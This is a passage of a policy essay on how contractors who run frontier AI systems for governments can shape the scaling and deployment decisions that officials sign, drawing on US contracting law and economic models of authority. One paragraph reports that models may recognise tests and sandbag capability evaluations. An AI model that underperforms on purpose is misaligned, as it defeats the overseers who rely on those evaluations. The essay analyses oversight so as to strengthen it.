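# Contractor-Prepared Government Decisions on Scaling and Deploying AGI

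## Who decides and who prepares the decision when a contractor runs a frontier AI system

Governments often own facilities that companies run for them, such as laboratories and weapons plants. When a company runs a very capable AI system for a government, it usually knows far more about the system than the government does. The company trains the system, tests it, and writes the papers that an official reads before approving the next step. In a contractor-prepared decision, a government officer holds the legal authority and signs, but a contractor has done most of the work leading up to the signature. Such an approval can be lawful and still decide very little if the official had no practical way to reach a different answer.

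Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Experts dispute whether any present system qualifies, but this matters little here because the same difficulty arises with any frontier system (one of the most capable of its day) that a government might build. The operator is the contractor that trains, runs and tests the system for the government. The deciding official is the government officer with legal authority to approve, change or refuse what the operator proposes.

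### What there is to decide, and on what evidence

A scaling decision is a decision to begin or continue a training run that would make the system more capable. Developers first pre-train a large model, which teaches it general patterns from an enormous body of data, and then post-train it to shape its behaviour and sharpen particular skills. An official could reasonably ask for a decision before either stage, and also whenever the computation used to train the model has grown by a set amount. Companies have set different amounts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms), while Anthropic set the interval at a factor of four and Google DeepMind at a factor of six. Under the sixfold rule, effective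 compute could double about two and a half times before new tests were required.

A deployment decision settles who may use the system, for what, and with which permissions and safeguards. Permissions can matter more than the number of users. A system that can read an agency's files and run code poses different risks from the same system answering questions in a chat window. Use inside the project also counts as deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even if only the developers use a system, a thief could steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the developers could misuse it. A government that waits for a wider release before deciding anything may therefore act too late.

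Officials rely on evaluations for both kinds of decision. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might measure whether the system can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether a determined user can get it to comply with requests it is meant to refuse. The score depends partly on the system and partly on how many attempts the testers allow, which tools they supply, and how hard they try. A low score on a dangerous skill may therefore mean that the system lacks the skill, or only that the test was weak.

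Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can learn to distinguish testing from real use, so they might deliberately underperform on a capability test, which is known as "sandbagging". Many tests also check only for abilities well below the level of danger that would most worry an official. For example, the sample tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in OpenAI's framework could show only whether a model stayed in the framework's "low" risk category. Hastings-Woodhouse wants developers to build "limit evals" instead, which would test for abilities sufficient to cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through the whole process of making a bioweapon. These would be expensive to run. Until they exist, someone with expertise has to judge how much a given set of results proves.

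In a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, most of the technical expertise belongs to the contractor. The state owns the site and equipment, while a company, a university or a partnership of several organisations hires the staff and runs the facility day to day under contract. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy owns, works this way. The agency sets the mission, funds the work and keeps a much smaller staff to oversee it. The main advantage is that a contractor can recruit scientists faster than the civil service can and usually pay them more. For AGI, the government would own the data centre and the model weights, and the operator's engineers would do the training and testing. As owner, the agency would have the legal right to refuse the operator's proposals, but most of the people able to judge whether it should would work for the operator.

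### An invented case, from test plan to signature

In an invented case, an agency owns a frontier AI system that a contractor runs. The contractor recommends opening the system to 40,000 government users in 14 days and submits 50 evaluation results in support. The agency has six technical staff working on the matter.

The table follows this deployment decision through the ordinary division of labour, with no special safeguards added.

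| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The operator's staff choose what to test, how to test it, and which scores count as acceptable | Operator |
| Test runs | The operator's engineers run the tests on the system they manage | Operator |
| Results | The operator writes up and submits 50 results | Operator |
| Recommendation | The operator proposes 40,000 users and a 14-day timetable | Operator |
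| Staff review | Six agency staff read the material and put questions to the operator | Agency, working from the operator's material |
| Advice | Agency staff tell the official what they make of the proposal | Agency |
| Signature | The official approves, changes or refuses the proposal | Deciding official |

Fourteen days include about ten working days, so six people have 60 working days between them, or 1.2 days for each result if they do nothing else. That is probably enough time to read a result closely and ask the operator about it. It is unlikely to be enough to repeat many of the tests, and it leaves no time to consider tests the operator never ran. The official may extend the timetable, which is only the operator's proposal, but needs a reason to do so with any confidence. That reason would most likely come from the same staff who are short of time.

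An operator can narrow an official's choices without acting in bad faith. Its recommendation may be entirely sound, and the engineers who built the system probably know better than anyone where it fails, so a government team new to the system might well write worse tests. US law reserves some work, called inherently governmental functions, for federal employees, and the official clearly has to sign the decision. It is harder to determine how much choice the official still has by the time the papers arrive.

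### Proposals for a state AGI project

Nobody had publicly reported a US government AGI project of this kind by the end of October 2026. The newest federal body in the field is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead in early October. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, and consumer and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* describes Clayton's job as developing plans for responding to threats that superintelligent systems make possible. That job does not give him an AI system to train or deploy. On October 30, Ackerman (2026) was still urging the government to take over the companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. A classified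 project would be kept out of the news, however, and none of this shows what other countries may be doing.

Proposals for a project differ sharply in how thoroughly they address who would decide. The most official one came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to monitor the national security side of trade with China. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would assign the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US system for ranking defence orders, so that suppliers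 would have to serve it ahead of other customers.

Contractors would thus do much of the work, as they did in the original Manhattan Project, when DuPont built and ran the plutonium facilities at Hanford and the University of California ran Los Alamos. In its recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission specified who would buy the system and how fast, but it left the rest to Congress, including who would decide whether a training run should go ahead and who may use the result.

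Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a project in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of it by 2027 or 2028 and did not think it would need literal nationalisation. The Department of Defense might instead deal with the AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of the main cloud providers, the AI laboratories and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

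Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command, rather than company chief executives, to make scaling decisions. He imagines a case in which measurements of the system's alignment (whether it does what its makers intend) look ambiguous, and project leaders are considering delaying the next training run by three months. Intelligence reports then arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He admits in *Situational Awareness* that he is not confident a government project would handle this competently, and argues only that startups would do worse. His argument is about who should give the order, and he calls the practical details "a story for another day". In a project run like a defence contract, the people measuring alignment would probably work for the contractor.

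Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that by May 21, 2026 the laboratories had not merged and the government had not created the proposed project under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry for national defence. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call the prediction false.

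Hastings-Woodhouse gives by far the most detailed answer, taking no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development but asking how to make it safer if it does. The paper, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, proposes that a civilian-led board of technical experts make the main decisions. Congress would give the board binding authority over matters such as training new models and expanding their permissions. At each checkpoint, the project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The checkpoints would fall before and after pre-training, before internal use, and before any grant of access to further systems, data or computing power. The board could let the project proceed only by a supermajority, but a simple majority would be enough for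 lower-risk decisions that it could reverse.

Stopping would be much easier than proceeding. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated contact, but keeping it halted would require increasingly senior approval. The President could order a halt alone. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote off switch, so the President's order would have to go through a designated person inside the project. If a contractor runs the project, that person might be the contractor's employee.

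The safety cases have the same problem. The board would decide, but the technical teams would write the document it decides on, and the paper envisages contractors as well as government employees working on the project. Hastings-Woodhouse partly guards against this with an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Requiring an affirmative case also helps, because weak evidence then counts against going ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that believed it was in a race would find pauses hard to accept, which is presumably why the paper recommends that Congress make the board's authority binding.

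### Executive Order 14409

The closest thing the US has to such an arrangement differs in that the companies own and run the models and the government asks to see them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The same agencies must design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On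 AI And Cybersecurity*).

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, makes what the order calls "such a determination". The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the designation of a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, so that the director sets the standard and then applies it. The article argues that nobody outside has the standing and expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in assessors from federally funded research and development centers (contractor-run institutions that work for a government sponsor under limits on outside work), with federal agencies keeping the final say. Unlike in the invented case, where the operator controls the tests, government staff write the benchmark under the order. This is a real gain in independence, but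 they have at most 30 days with a model that somebody else built.

They also have very little to decide at the end of it. Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading the section as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. The order therefore gives no official the power to:

- require a developer to submit a model;
- stop or postpone a release, whatever the tests have found;
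- approve or refuse a training run;
- set the permissions and safeguards under which the public uses a model.

The closest the order comes to a deployment decision is the choice of trusted partners, which developers and the government make together. Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for this choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define covered models narrowly, or the review period is too short to find the risks.

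The order leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and the administration has been willing to act outside the framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes as far as to call the new system de facto licensing, although the administration has not published the testing framework. A companion memorandum of June 5, 2026 is closer to the invented case. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own professionals, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. An agency following it will have to make deployment decisions about systems that a company built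 and knows best.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the government's review under the order works. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. But the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, so the people who would normally check the NSA director's judgement may never see the basis for it.

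## Separating contractor advice from decisions that officials must make

US contracting rules allow a company to advise the government but not to decide for it. Congress and the agencies wrote these rules for service contracts in general, so an agency that hired an operator for an AGI system would have to apply them. The main difficulty is telling when advice has become a decision.

### The statutory definition

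The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets contracting policy in the White House's Office of Management and Budget, adopted this definition in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The definition covers using discretion in applying federal authority and using value judgements in making decisions for the government. Examples include binding the United States to a course of action and exercising ultimate control over the use of government property, including intangible property. Model weights owned by the government would presumably count as such property, so an official would have to decide who may use them.

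The definition does not normally include gathering information for officials or giving them advice, opinions, recommendations or ideas. Read literally, this exception covers almost everything the operator did in the invented case. The operator's evaluation results were information, and its proposal to open the system was a recommendation. The word "normally" suggests that the exception has limits, but Congress did not explain what they are.

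### GAO on options and signatures

The Government Accountability Office (GAO, then the General Accounting Office), Congress's auditor, was working on that question well before 1998, because OMB was already using nearly the same definition. In 1981 GAO reported that the Departments of Energy and Defense had used contractors to substantially determine or influence national energy policy and to identify defence requirements. Agency officials often replied that contractors only advised. GAO (1991) repeated its answer from ten years earlier, that a contractor is administering rather than advising when it is so involved in basic management that it limits the agency's ability to develop and consider options other than the contractor's.

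To apply this test, an auditor has to examine the agency at least as closely as the contractor. Two agencies could buy the same study from the same firm, and one might pass and the other fail because only the first had staff who could have developed a different plan. GAO accepted that each situation needs its own examination, which makes the test hard to apply from paperwork. When GAO reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency in 1982, it could not tell whether contractors had overstepped, because OMB had never described where assistance ended. GAO had similar doubts after reviewing a later sample of 108 contracts.

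By 1991 GAO had added a point about signatures. In June 1990 it held two symposiums with officials, contractors, unions and academics, and afterwards it argued that decision-making power means more than being "a final authority or signatory to a document". Officials should exercise discretion and make value judgements throughout the process, and they should know enough to judge a policy recommendation for themselves. GAO also suggested guidelines for agencies thinking of hiring consultants. In short, an agency should:

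- write a contract detailed enough to fix the assignments, responsibilities and products;
- keep the technical ability to prescribe, monitor and evaluate the work, and not let it erode from one contract to the next;
- keep the institutional memory inside the agency;
- maintain competition, so that no contractor gains exclusive expertise and becomes a monopolist;
- have officials approve the analysis that leads to the options, as well as make the final choice;
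- hire for a definite period, and use government employees if the need is long or indefinite;
- watch for conflicts of interest;
- compare the cost of a contractor with the cost of employees, although cost may not matter where the work is governmental.

An AGI operator would have trouble meeting several of these guidelines from the start. It would know how the model was trained, no rival would know that model as well, and the need for its services would have no obvious end. Applied strictly, the guideline on duration would rule out most government-owned laboratories that contractors run. It therefore cannot serve as a firm rule for this kind of project, and GAO offered it only as a suggestion.

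The guideline on approving the analysis is more useful. In the invented case, it would have required officials to approve the test plan before the operator ran any tests. The agency became involved only when the results arrived, so the arrangement did not meet the guideline, however carefully the six staff read the results.

### Policy Letter 11-01

Twenty years later OFPP put similar ideas into a policy letter for the executive branch. It mistakenly addressed the letter only to civilian agencies at first, then extended it to defence in a February 2012 correction, which appears in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012).

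About 30,000 people sent the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) the same form letter, asking it to widen the definition of inherently governmental work, which contractors may not do, to include "closely associated" functions. Contractors may perform these functions, but they are close enough to inherently governmental work to need extra oversight. OFPP refused because a ban would deprive agencies of contractors' expertise, including that of federally funded research and development centers. Instead, it requires agencies to consider using their own employees first and to supervise any contractor more closely.

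To classify work, an agency first checks it against a list of functions that only federal employees may perform, such as determining agency policy. If the work is not on the list and no statute reserves it, the agency applies two tests. Work that meets either test is inherently governmental. The first test covers exercises of sovereign power, such as arresting someone. The second concerns discretion, and Section 5-1(a)(1)(ii) divides it into three clauses, all of which matter for an AGI project.

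Under clause (A), officials must make any choice that would commit the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing guidance already limits that choice. The guidance must specify a range of acceptable decisions and provide for meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval where necessary. An agency could therefore let an operator add users up to a fixed number as long as certain scores stayed within set limits. Officials would have made the important choice when they set those limits and the maximum number of users.

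Under clause (B), a contractor may exercise discretion that could influence officials if it has no authority to decide the overall course of action and an official can override it. It may develop options or carry out a course already chosen. OFPP gives examples of discretion that contractors exercise "routinely, and properly", including emphasising certain conclusions, choosing techniques and, unless the contract specifies otherwise, deciding "how frequently to test". An AGI operator could cite the last example to defend setting its own testing schedule.

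Clause (C) limits that permission. A contractor may not do the work if its involvement is so extensive, or its product so close to the final agency product, that it effectively preempts the officials' decision-making, meaning that they keep the authority but no longer exercise their own judgement. To prevent this, OFPP wants a contract that carefully defines the contractor's responsibilities, and enough trained federal staff to make independent, informed evaluations of the work. Agencies should also consider whether time constraints or other conditions could weaken their control or restrict their final approval. If so, having the government do the work itself may be the only way to keep control.

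An agency cannot always solve the problem by supervising more closely. If officials direct a contractor's staff as though they were government employees, the contract may become a "personal services" contract, which agencies generally need special legal authority to use. If adequate control would require that kind of direction, OFPP tells agencies not to contract out the work.

Under section 5-2(a)(3), before an agency awards the contract, it must add an analysis to the contract file establishing that the contractor's role would not preempt or inappropriately restrict senior managers' ability to develop and consider options or to take another course. The wording closely resembles GAO's 1981 test, but here the agency has to predict the answer, which is hard to do for a frontier system. An agency might sign a five-year contract when its staff can still follow the operator's work, and find three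 years later that only the operator's engineers understand the newest model. OFPP does tell agencies to keep reviewing their contractors' work after the award, so an agency can revisit its original finding.

Section 5-4(a) requires officials who rely on a contractor's work to take steps to ensure that the final action reflects the independent conclusions of agency officials. In the explanation published with the letter, OFPP said an approval is a "rubber stamp" when the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot independently evaluate the draft or consider alternatives to it. OFPP was discussing documents about contract prices, but it added that review must be meaningful whenever an official approves a contractor's draft.

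### How clauses (B) and (C) pull against each other

Clause (B) depends on whether an official has the power to override the contractor, and clause (C) on whether the official is in a position to use that power. In a government-owned project, the power would almost always exist, so nearly any arrangement would pass if (B) were the only test.

Someone who applied clause (C) alone might condemn some very good work. A thorough operator might submit complete results, worked-out options and a draft approval with conditions attached. That package would be much closer to a final agency product than a careless report with gaps that officials would have to fill, so a literal reader of (C) would object more to the thorough operator than to the careless one.

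Clause (B) permits only work that is consistent with the section's other restrictions, so (C) should prevail where the two conflict. Under (C), a polished draft is a problem only if it effectively preempts the officials' judgement. It does not do so if agency staff had the time and knowledge to write a different draft. This reading is probably right, and it depends on the agency's own capacity, which is also GAO's concern.

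OFPP still sets no measurable threshold, such as a staffing ratio or minimum review period. In the invented case, the agency's lawyer could rely on (B) and point out that the official was free to refuse the proposal or extend the timetable. An auditor could reply under (C) that six people with 1.2 days for each result had little chance of reaching independent conclusions. The auditor has the better argument, since OFPP names time constraints as a reason for concern. A six-week timetable would weaken that argument somewhat by giving the same staff 3.6 days for each result, but they would still be reading only the tests the operator chose to run.

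OFPP rejected another approach, which some commenters called a "principal-agent" test. It would have reserved a function for federal employees if having outsiders perform it could create serious risks because they are hard to control. OFPP thought the test was unlikely to identify significantly different functions and might confuse agencies. That may well have been true of the services agencies were buying in 2011. For a frontier AI system, where the possible harm and the gap in knowledge are both large, the test would probably have reserved more of the evaluation work for federal employees.

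The rule against contractors performing inherently governmental work would be hard to enforce at an AGI agency. If the agency cannot regain control of such work through better oversight, OFPP expects it to bring the work in-house on an accelerated schedule. The agency would then have to hire people able to train and test frontier models. It probably could not do so quickly, since that difficulty would have been a large part of its reason for hiring a contractor.

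### The Energy Department's hearing examiners

A 1989 dispute concerned whether an agency can justify using a contractor by arguing that the contractor only makes recommendations. The Energy Department had contracted for the services of a hearing examiner and a personnel security review examiner. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, concluded in an opinion of December 29, 1989, that these services were quasi-judicial and that the department should not buy them by contract. According to GAO's 1991 account, the department objected that the hearing examiner only advised a senior official, who made the final determination.

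The department correctly described where the legal authority lay, and its argument almost exactly matched the exception the FAIR Act later made for recommendations. If influence alone made work governmental, agencies could hardly hire expert advisers, because the purpose of their advice is to influence decisions.

OMB nevertheless agreed with the Comptroller General about the hearing examiner because, before making the recommendation, the examiner ruled on evidence in a disputed matter and made specific findings. OMB regarded this work as using discretion in applying government authority. The senior official presumably worked from a record that the examiner had shaped. That official would have had to rehear the case to avoid the examiner's influence entirely.

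An operator's testers also decide which evidence to gather, and form a view of what it shows, before the official sees any of it. But a hearing examiner resolves a dispute over a particular person's position, which is close to a judge's work, and the federal lists now explicitly reserve security clearance hearings for federal employees. Testing an AI system for dangerous skills is not a hearing, so the opinion does not establish that federal employees must do it. It does rule out the blanket argument that a contractor's work cannot be governmental as long as an official makes the final determination.

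The department first made a similar defence of congressional testimony that contractors had drafted, telling the Comptroller General that its own staff reviewed every draft before adopting it. GAO records that the department later accepted that contractors must not draft testimony at all. Drafting testimony is still on the list of work reserved for officials.

### What remains in force in 2026

OFPP does not appear to have rescinded Policy Letter 11-01, but the letter's current status is unconfirmed, so an agency should check with OFPP before relying on it. Even if it remains in force, the letter is guidance, and its terms bar anyone from using it as a basis for challenging an agency's action. Those terms do not settle whether courts would intervene on other grounds.

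The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has gone through a large rewrite. On August 15, 2025, the FAR Council, made up of the agencies that issue the regulation, released a revised version of Part 7, which covers acquisition planning and inherently governmental functions. The revision aimed to move "away from prescriptive checklists", as the law firm Schwabe reported in *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24, and 44*. Agencies began using the new text through temporary deviations from the old one, which OMB (2026) describes as the first stage of the reform. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* has required defence contracting officers to use it since February 1, 2026.

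Formal rulemaking came later. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) reports that the first group of proposed rules, which included Part 7, was published on June 23, 2026, with comments due a month later. A second group covering other parts followed on September 18, and in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) the law firm Wiley expected the last proposals before the end of the year. Until a final rule takes effect, the rewritten text exists alongside the older codified version, FAR's *7.503 Policy*, which contains the same ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions.

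*FAR Overhaul* keeps the main structure of the earlier rules, including the ban on contracting out inherently governmental work and a list of 20 kinds of such work. A second list covers work that could "cross the line" into inherently governmental work depending on how the contractor or the government handles it, including analyses and strategy options that agency staff use to develop policy. Before an agency solicits bids, the agency head or a designated official must still determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. That assessment should emphasise how far "conditions and facts" restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who use the contractor's work.

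The rewritten Part 7 omits clause (C)'s language on preemption, its warning about time constraints, and the required finding that senior managers can still consider other options. The written determination addresses some of these concerns, since a 14-day timetable is a condition that could restrict an official's discretion. But a contracting officer who consulted only the FAR would find no instruction to ask whether the agency could develop its own alternative. The status of the 2011 letter therefore matters, because without it the government would lose its most explicit statement of the problem.

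A military AGI project would face further requirements. The Department of War requires the written determination to use its own workforce guidance. It allows contractors to perform closely associated acquisition functions only if suitable military or civilian personnel cannot reasonably do the work themselves but will oversee the contract. These stricter conditions cover work such as helping to evaluate bids, but they probably would not cover an operator's report on its own model unless the department used the report to support a purchase.

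### Ten tasks in the invented case

None of the federal lists mentions AI evaluations or training runs, so applying them to the invented case takes some judgement. In the table, "stated" means that the FAIR Act definition or the policy letter directly describes that kind of work. "Inferred" means that the placement extends the rules to work they do not name.

| Task | Who may do it | Reason | Status |
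|---|---|---|---|
| Setting risk thresholds | Officials; the operator may propose them | Deciding how much risk to accept is a form of agency policy | Inferred |
| Designing tests | Operator, with extra oversight | Clause (B) allows contractors to choose techniques, but the choice of tests shapes the decision | Partly inferred |
| Running tests | Operator | Gathering information is normally open to contractors | Stated |
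| Interpreting results | Operator, if agency staff can check the interpretation | Analysis that supports policy is closely associated work | Partly inferred |
| Drafting options | Operator, with extra oversight | The list of closely associated work includes strategy options | Stated |
| Recommending | Operator | The FAIR Act normally leaves recommendations open to contractors | Stated |
| Approving | Deciding official | Approval commits the government to one of several courses of action | Stated |
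| Setting conditions | Deciding official | Users, permissions and safeguards determine how government property is used | Inferred |
| Monitoring | Operator may collect the data; officials judge compliance | Final judgements on a contractor's performance are inherently governmental | Partly inferred |
| Halting | Operator, under rules set in advance; officials decide whether to resume | Clause (A) allows a contractor discretion within a specified range | Inferred |

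An operator would be most likely to dispute that officials must set the risk thresholds, since choosing a passing score looks like technical work, and part of it is. An engineer can report that a model succeeded in 30 percent of its attempts at a hacking task and explain how reliable that figure is. Whether 30 percent is tolerable in a system open to 40,000 people is a value judgement, and value judgements in government decisions are central to the FAIR Act definition. In the invented case, the operator's staff chose which scores counted as acceptable, so on this reading they had taken over part of the official's decision before anyone ran a test.

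Halting is difficult for a different reason, which is that waiting for an official could be dangerous if a system is behaving badly. The agency should therefore want the operator's staff to be able to stop the system at once, and can authorise them by writing the triggers into the contract. Resuming would expose the government to the risk again, and might require someone to judge that the original problem no longer mattered. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal has a similar asymmetry.

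The table also has a weakness that comes from the policy letter. OFPP encourages agencies to divide a function into separate activities, because some may be suitable for a contractor when others are not. This helps with classification, but it can hide how large a contractor's overall role is. In the invented case, the agency could defend each of the operator's assignments separately and still find that the operator had done nearly all the preparation.

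Clause (C) concerns the contractor's involvement as a whole, and OFPP tells agencies to consider the totality of the circumstances. An agency should therefore consider how many consecutive tasks the operator performs, as well as whether it may perform each one. Taking back even one task would help. For example, agency staff who don't have time to rerun the tests could still write their own assessment of the most important results before reading the operator's.

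## How control of the tests and the options can settle the outcome

OFPP did not explain how an honest contractor could preempt the judgement of an official who is free to refuse. Economists have described several ways this can happen, in work on bosses who know less than their subordinates, committees with the sole power to propose a budget, and prosecutors who choose what to investigate. This work was not about AI, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

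### Advice that the official cannot check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In its model, a principal with the right to decide and an agent who works for her face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Both choose how hard to investigate, and each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The agent then recommends a project, which the principal may reject.

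A principal who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. If she has learned nothing, she has three options. She could choose a project blindly, but at least one project would be very bad for her. She could do nothing and gain nothing. Or she could accept the agent's recommendation, which suits the agent best but, by assumption, also benefits her on average. She therefore accepts it, and the agent has real authority without formal authority.

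Suppose the best deployment plan is worth 100 to the official, and the operator's favourite plan is worth 60 to the official on average. Agency staff learn enough to judge the plans in 20 percent of cases, and the operator learns enough in 90 percent. The official's choice prevails in the 20 percent of cases where staff are informed. In 72 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.9) only the operator is informed, and its plan goes through because refusing it would leave the official with nothing instead of an expected 60. In the remaining 8 percent nobody knows enough to act. If agency staff could judge the plans in half the cases, the share of cases decided by the operator's plan would fall to 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9), provided the operator investigated as hard as before.

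Aghion and Tirole doubt that closer oversight would help. An agent who expects the principal to overrule him gains less from finding a project he likes, so he makes less effort. They conclude that a firm does best when its boss has more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they can then trust her not to interfere too much. That is a weak reason to give six people 50 results to review. An operator's contract requires it to do the testing, and the agency can insist on this however often the official disagrees with the recommendation. The agency may still find it hard to enforce effort beyond the contract's minimum.

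Urgency also strengthens the agent. If the principal starts checking only when the proposal arrives, each day of checking delays the benefit. Checking is worth less when the project will soon be obsolete, so she investigates only superficially. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so an official would feel this pressure even without a 14-day timetable. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that an agent with a self-serving project might submit it late to reduce the chance of being overruled, although a principal who understood this could treat lateness as a warning.

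The assumption that the agent's favourite project benefits the principal on average fits AGI least well. Suppose nine proposals in ten are worth 10 to the official and the tenth is worth −100. The average is −1, so an uninformed official should refuse them all. Aghion and Tirole consider a related case in a footnote, where one of the possible projects would harm the principal. She can then use her formal authority to extract information, by approving a proposal only if the agent first shows that it is not the harmful one.

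This requires evidence that the principal can verify herself. The safety cases that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would put a similar burden of proof on the project's technical teams. But if the agency's staff could not check a safety case, the official would again have to choose between trusting the operator and refusing.

### A proposal that the official can only take or leave

An official may fully understand a proposal and still end up with something far from what they wanted. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. Someone such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters decide in a single vote whether to approve it or get a fallback amount, usually fixed by law. The proposer wants the largest budget that will pass, knows what voters want, and faces no competing proposal.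 Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level.

The same reasoning can be applied to an AGI system by replacing the voters with one official and the budget with the breadth of deployment, on a scale from 0 (nobody uses the system) to 100 (the widest use the operator could want). In this example, the official's ideal is 30, refusal yields 0, and the official dislikes a deployment that is too broad exactly as much as one that is too narrow by the same amount. Refusal and a breadth of 60 are both 30 points from the ideal, so the official will accept anything up to 60. An operator that wants the broadest possible deployment proposes 60. The official approves, although 60 is no better for the official than refusing and much worse than 30.

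Refusal can also leave the agency worse off than if it had never considered the system, for example if it has already shut down the software that the system was meant to replace. If that outcome counts as −10, refusal is 40 points from the official's ideal and the limit rises to 70. In general, the limit is twice the ideal minus the fallback, so the operator can ask for one more point for each point by which refusal gets worse.

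Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. They also warned that a reform then before Congress might strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. The reform would have required agencies to justify the budget of each federal programme from zero every five years, and a legislature unwilling to let a programme close might approve a larger budget than it wanted.

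An AGI agency could repeat this mistake by making every authorisation lapse completely unless the official renews it. In the example, the operator can win approval for up to 60 if the fallback is 0, but only up to 40 if the fallback is an existing deployment of 20. A complete lapse would still make sense if the official preferred no deployment to 20, perhaps after a serious incident.

In the original model, the proposer cannot change the fallback. An AGI operator might be able to change it by advising the agency to retire old software early or by promising users access before the official has approved it. Outside events can also change the fallback. In Aschenbrenner's imagined case, the theft of the weights would make a delay look much worse. The official might then accept a training run that they would have refused the day before, even though nobody has learned anything new about its safety.

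The model may apply even to an official who has the power to change proposals, because changing the number of users from 40,000 to 30,000 may be difficult in practice. The operator might have tested only the version for 40,000 users, so agency staff would not know whether the safeguards worked with different permissions. The operator might also say, perhaps truthfully, that redesigning the system for a smaller group would take three months. Unless somebody else can work out a usable version for 30,000 users, the official is in nearly the same position as the voters.

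The operator will not always push the official to the limit. If its own ideal is 45, it will propose 45. It may also leave a margin if it is unsure where the limit lies. Romer and Rosenthal (1979) studied a similar uncertainty about voter turnout in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*. These considerations lower the proposal somewhat, but they give the official no way to get to 30.

### An honest test that is too lenient

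When the official relies on evidence instead of the operator's opinion, the operator can still gain considerable influence by choosing the test, even if it reports every result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses which investigation to conduct, and must by law report the full outcome.

The prosecutor and the judge both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor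 designed the investigation.

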